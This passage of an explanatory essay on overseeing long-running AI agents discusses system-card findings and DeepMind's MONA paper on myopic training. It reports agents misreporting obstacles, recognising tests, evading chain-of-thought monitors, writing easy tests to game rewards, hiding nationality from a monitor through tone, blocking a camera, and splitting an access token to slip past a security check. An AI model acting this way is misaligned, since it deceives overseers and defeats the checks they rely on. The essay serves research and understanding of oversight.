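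The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of its tests, and the blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that involve agents' work. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported what it had done, and OpenAI is still investigating why. So a milder form of one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been acceptable in a product.

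The test results have also become harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and so regards similar scores as a step backwards. An agent that recognises a test can stay within its scope during the test even if it would exceed that scope on a customer's computers. OpenAI was more reassuring about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, noting in its safety overview that most of its evidence of evasion came from tests that had instructed the model to evade, and that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions.

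### Short-sighted training for long tasks

Developers could also try to remove an agent's reason to plan far ahead. *MONA*, a January 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a training method for this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its senior author, Rohin Shah, expects training attempts to last a month at most.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as its own. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a judgment that the overseer makes immediately. In situation *s*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises:

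r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the step, and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the job. Later events don't change the reward for an earlier step, so each step is a separate episode. The agent can still do useful work on a long project, but it relies on the overseer to look ahead.

Consider an agent that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It can write thorough tests or very easy ones. With invented scores, its options are:

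| Tests written at step 1 | Immediate reward plus approval at step 1 | Reward for passing them at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with no discount compares the totals, 1.3 and 1.7, and reinforces the easy tests. MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.7 when it updates the first step, so it reinforces the thorough tests. At the second step, the agent writes the best program it can for the tests it has. The overseer only needs to slightly prefer thorough tests, even if they don't notice that easy tests are a way of cheating.

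If the overseer had preferred the easy tests, MONA would have reinforced those. It also doesn't prevent one-step cheats, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues call the two-step version "multi-step reward hacking", in which two or more actions together earn a high reward that none of them could earn alone. They aim to leave developers with only the single-step kind, which they think is often easier to detect.

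### Results against ordinary reinforcement learning

The DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, each with an opportunity for a multi-step cheat. Both methods got the same rewards at each step, and the only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards affect earlier actions. Scoring each step was not enough on its own to prevent the cheating.

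In one environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers asked for ten tests per problem and scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write simple tests and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. These results held across ten training runs.

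In another environment, the agent reviewed made-up loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained agent learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. It scored higher than an agent should be able to without using nationality, and rarely triggered the penalty. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without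 that information, and changing the nationality did not affect its results.

A mistake in the loan experiment makes the cause of the hiding less clear. In one run, the researchers rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, but the agent still hid nationality. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this influenced what the agent learned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that MONA prevented the coordination between the two steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor taught the agent to hide.

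The third environment allowed longer plans. An agent on a grid had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Each block earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01, so an agent could gain by blocking the camera's view and then pushing in both blocks, as long as this took fewer than 100 extra moves. Agents with a longer planning horizon blocked the camera, but agents that planned only one step ahead, guided by the overseer's approval, did not.

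Farquhar and colleagues also tried letting the overseer see outcomes before giving approval. In the loan environment, a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, which served as the approval for the rewritten application. The cheating returned because the agent learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to use nationality without detecting it. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks useful, not on how it turned out. This separates MONA from the many training methods that estimate a step's value by playing out the rest of the task.

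But MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent's goal will be short-sighted. An agent with a ten-year goal could still earn full approval, just as it could from the engineer who scored the checkout work on a forecast. The researchers acknowledge that a model might still pursue multi-step cheats that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, for instance if developers have given it a lasting character. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

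### Splitting a long job among short-lived agents

Developers can keep each agent's job short without a new training method. They can divide a long job into pieces, give each piece to a new agent with only the files and permissions it needs, and check the result before the next agent starts. The hourly reviews of a six-month project worked this way, and so did much of the Bun port. As Carlsmith's billion-dollar example illustrated, this arrangement can achieve more than the person in charge could plan alone.

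How well this works depends heavily on the checks. Suppose a 40-hour database migration consists of 20 two-hour pieces, and an agent gets each piece right 95% of the time. The checker accepts all good work, and a new agent repeats any piece that fails the check:

| Share of faulty pieces that the checker catches | Chance that the whole migration is right |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
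| 95% | 95% |

Some work is too hard to check at this rate. A reviewer can test a batch of moved records, but may not know whether an unusual first experiment will lead to a discovery six months later.

Steps that each look acceptable can also add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's long-running model disguised its actions from a security check by splitting an access token in two and rejoining the halves while its program ran. OpenAI concluded that its monitors therefore have to look at the whole sequence of actions. Its new monitor does this, and can pause a session and alert the user. MONA addresses the same problem through training, by giving the agent no reward at one step for preparing the next.

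Checks take time. If a person reviews each of the migration's 20 pieces and takes an average of four hours to start each review, the migration involves 40 hours of work and 80 hours of waiting. Automatic checks are much faster, but somebody still has to act on a warning. During the September incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised the alarm about the agent in training after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

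Dividing a job into short pieces also costs money, and the cost rises as the pieces get shorter. If a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each piece, 20 pieces take five hours. If the company divides the same job into 80 half-hour pieces, the reviews take 20 hours, half the time an engineer would have needed to do the migration alone. Each new agent must also read what the others have done. The DeepMind researchers advise making each step the largest that overseers can judge accurately, as long as an agent couldn't do unacceptable damage within it. They warn that this step might have to be quite short for very capable systems.

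OpenAI's experience suggests that users find checks a burden. The first version of its monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. It says it is doing this without weakening the safeguards, but anyone selling long-running agents will face the same pressure to let them keep working.

Splitting a job also does little to change goals that agents already have. A model with a lasting goal has the same goal in every piece of the job, and it can leave notes for the next agent. Short jobs and regular checks give it fewer chances to act on that goal, which is useful for safety but doesn't make such goals rarer.

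### When training on outcomes performs better

Developers may still train agents directly on the results of long jobs if those agents do better work, which was one of Carlsmith's concerns about supervising AI step by step. MONA's creators acknowledge that an agent trained their way will almost by definition earn less measured reward, because it learns only strategies that an overseer can see the point of. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Leading players at first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer scoring it on the spot would probably have marked it down. MONA's creators still believe that agents trained this way could exceed human performance, since people can judge plans that are better than the ones they can make.

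The experiments provide little evidence about how much a company would lose by using MONA to train an agent for a 40-hour job. In the programming exercise, the MONA agent wrote better programs than the ordinarily trained agent. In the loan exercise, ordinary training scored higher only by using forbidden information. But the researchers built both environments around a cheat, and each had just two steps. An environment with accurate rewards and no cheat would favour ordinary training more.

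In the grid environment, the gap depended on how accurate the overseer's approval was. The researchers added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead was enough to do the job properly. With poor approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but when it looked too far ahead, it blocked the camera again. The researchers call the compromise M-step myopia. The training counts actual rewards over the next *M* steps, adds the overseer's approval at the end and ignores everything afterwards. For developers, this means that short-sighted training sacrifices more performance when oversight is weak. They would have most reason to lengthen the horizon for long jobs whose results are hard to foresee.

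Whether a company accepts the cost also depends on who pays for the failures. Suppose training on outcomes makes an agent worth $100 more per job, but once in 1,000 jobs the agent oversteps its limits and does $150,000 of damage, an average of $150 per job. A customer who bears all the damage should choose the short-sighted agent, which is $50 better per job. If two-thirds of the damage falls on other people, the customer bears only $50 per job, and the agent trained on outcomes is $50 better for the customer. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so the demand for agents that respect limits may not reflect this kind of harm unless laws or public pressure make developers pay for it.

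Even the researchers who proposed MONA do not recommend it for today's systems. They think developers can still find and correct most cheating, and would prefer that they improve their monitoring first. They make an exception where a developer can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and doesn't trust its monitors to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. They expect the case for MONA to strengthen as models improve, particularly if models can copy themselves. Until then, most developers have little commercial reason to pay for training that keeps an agent's incentives short-term, because monitoring and spending limits can give customers much of the restraint they ask for.
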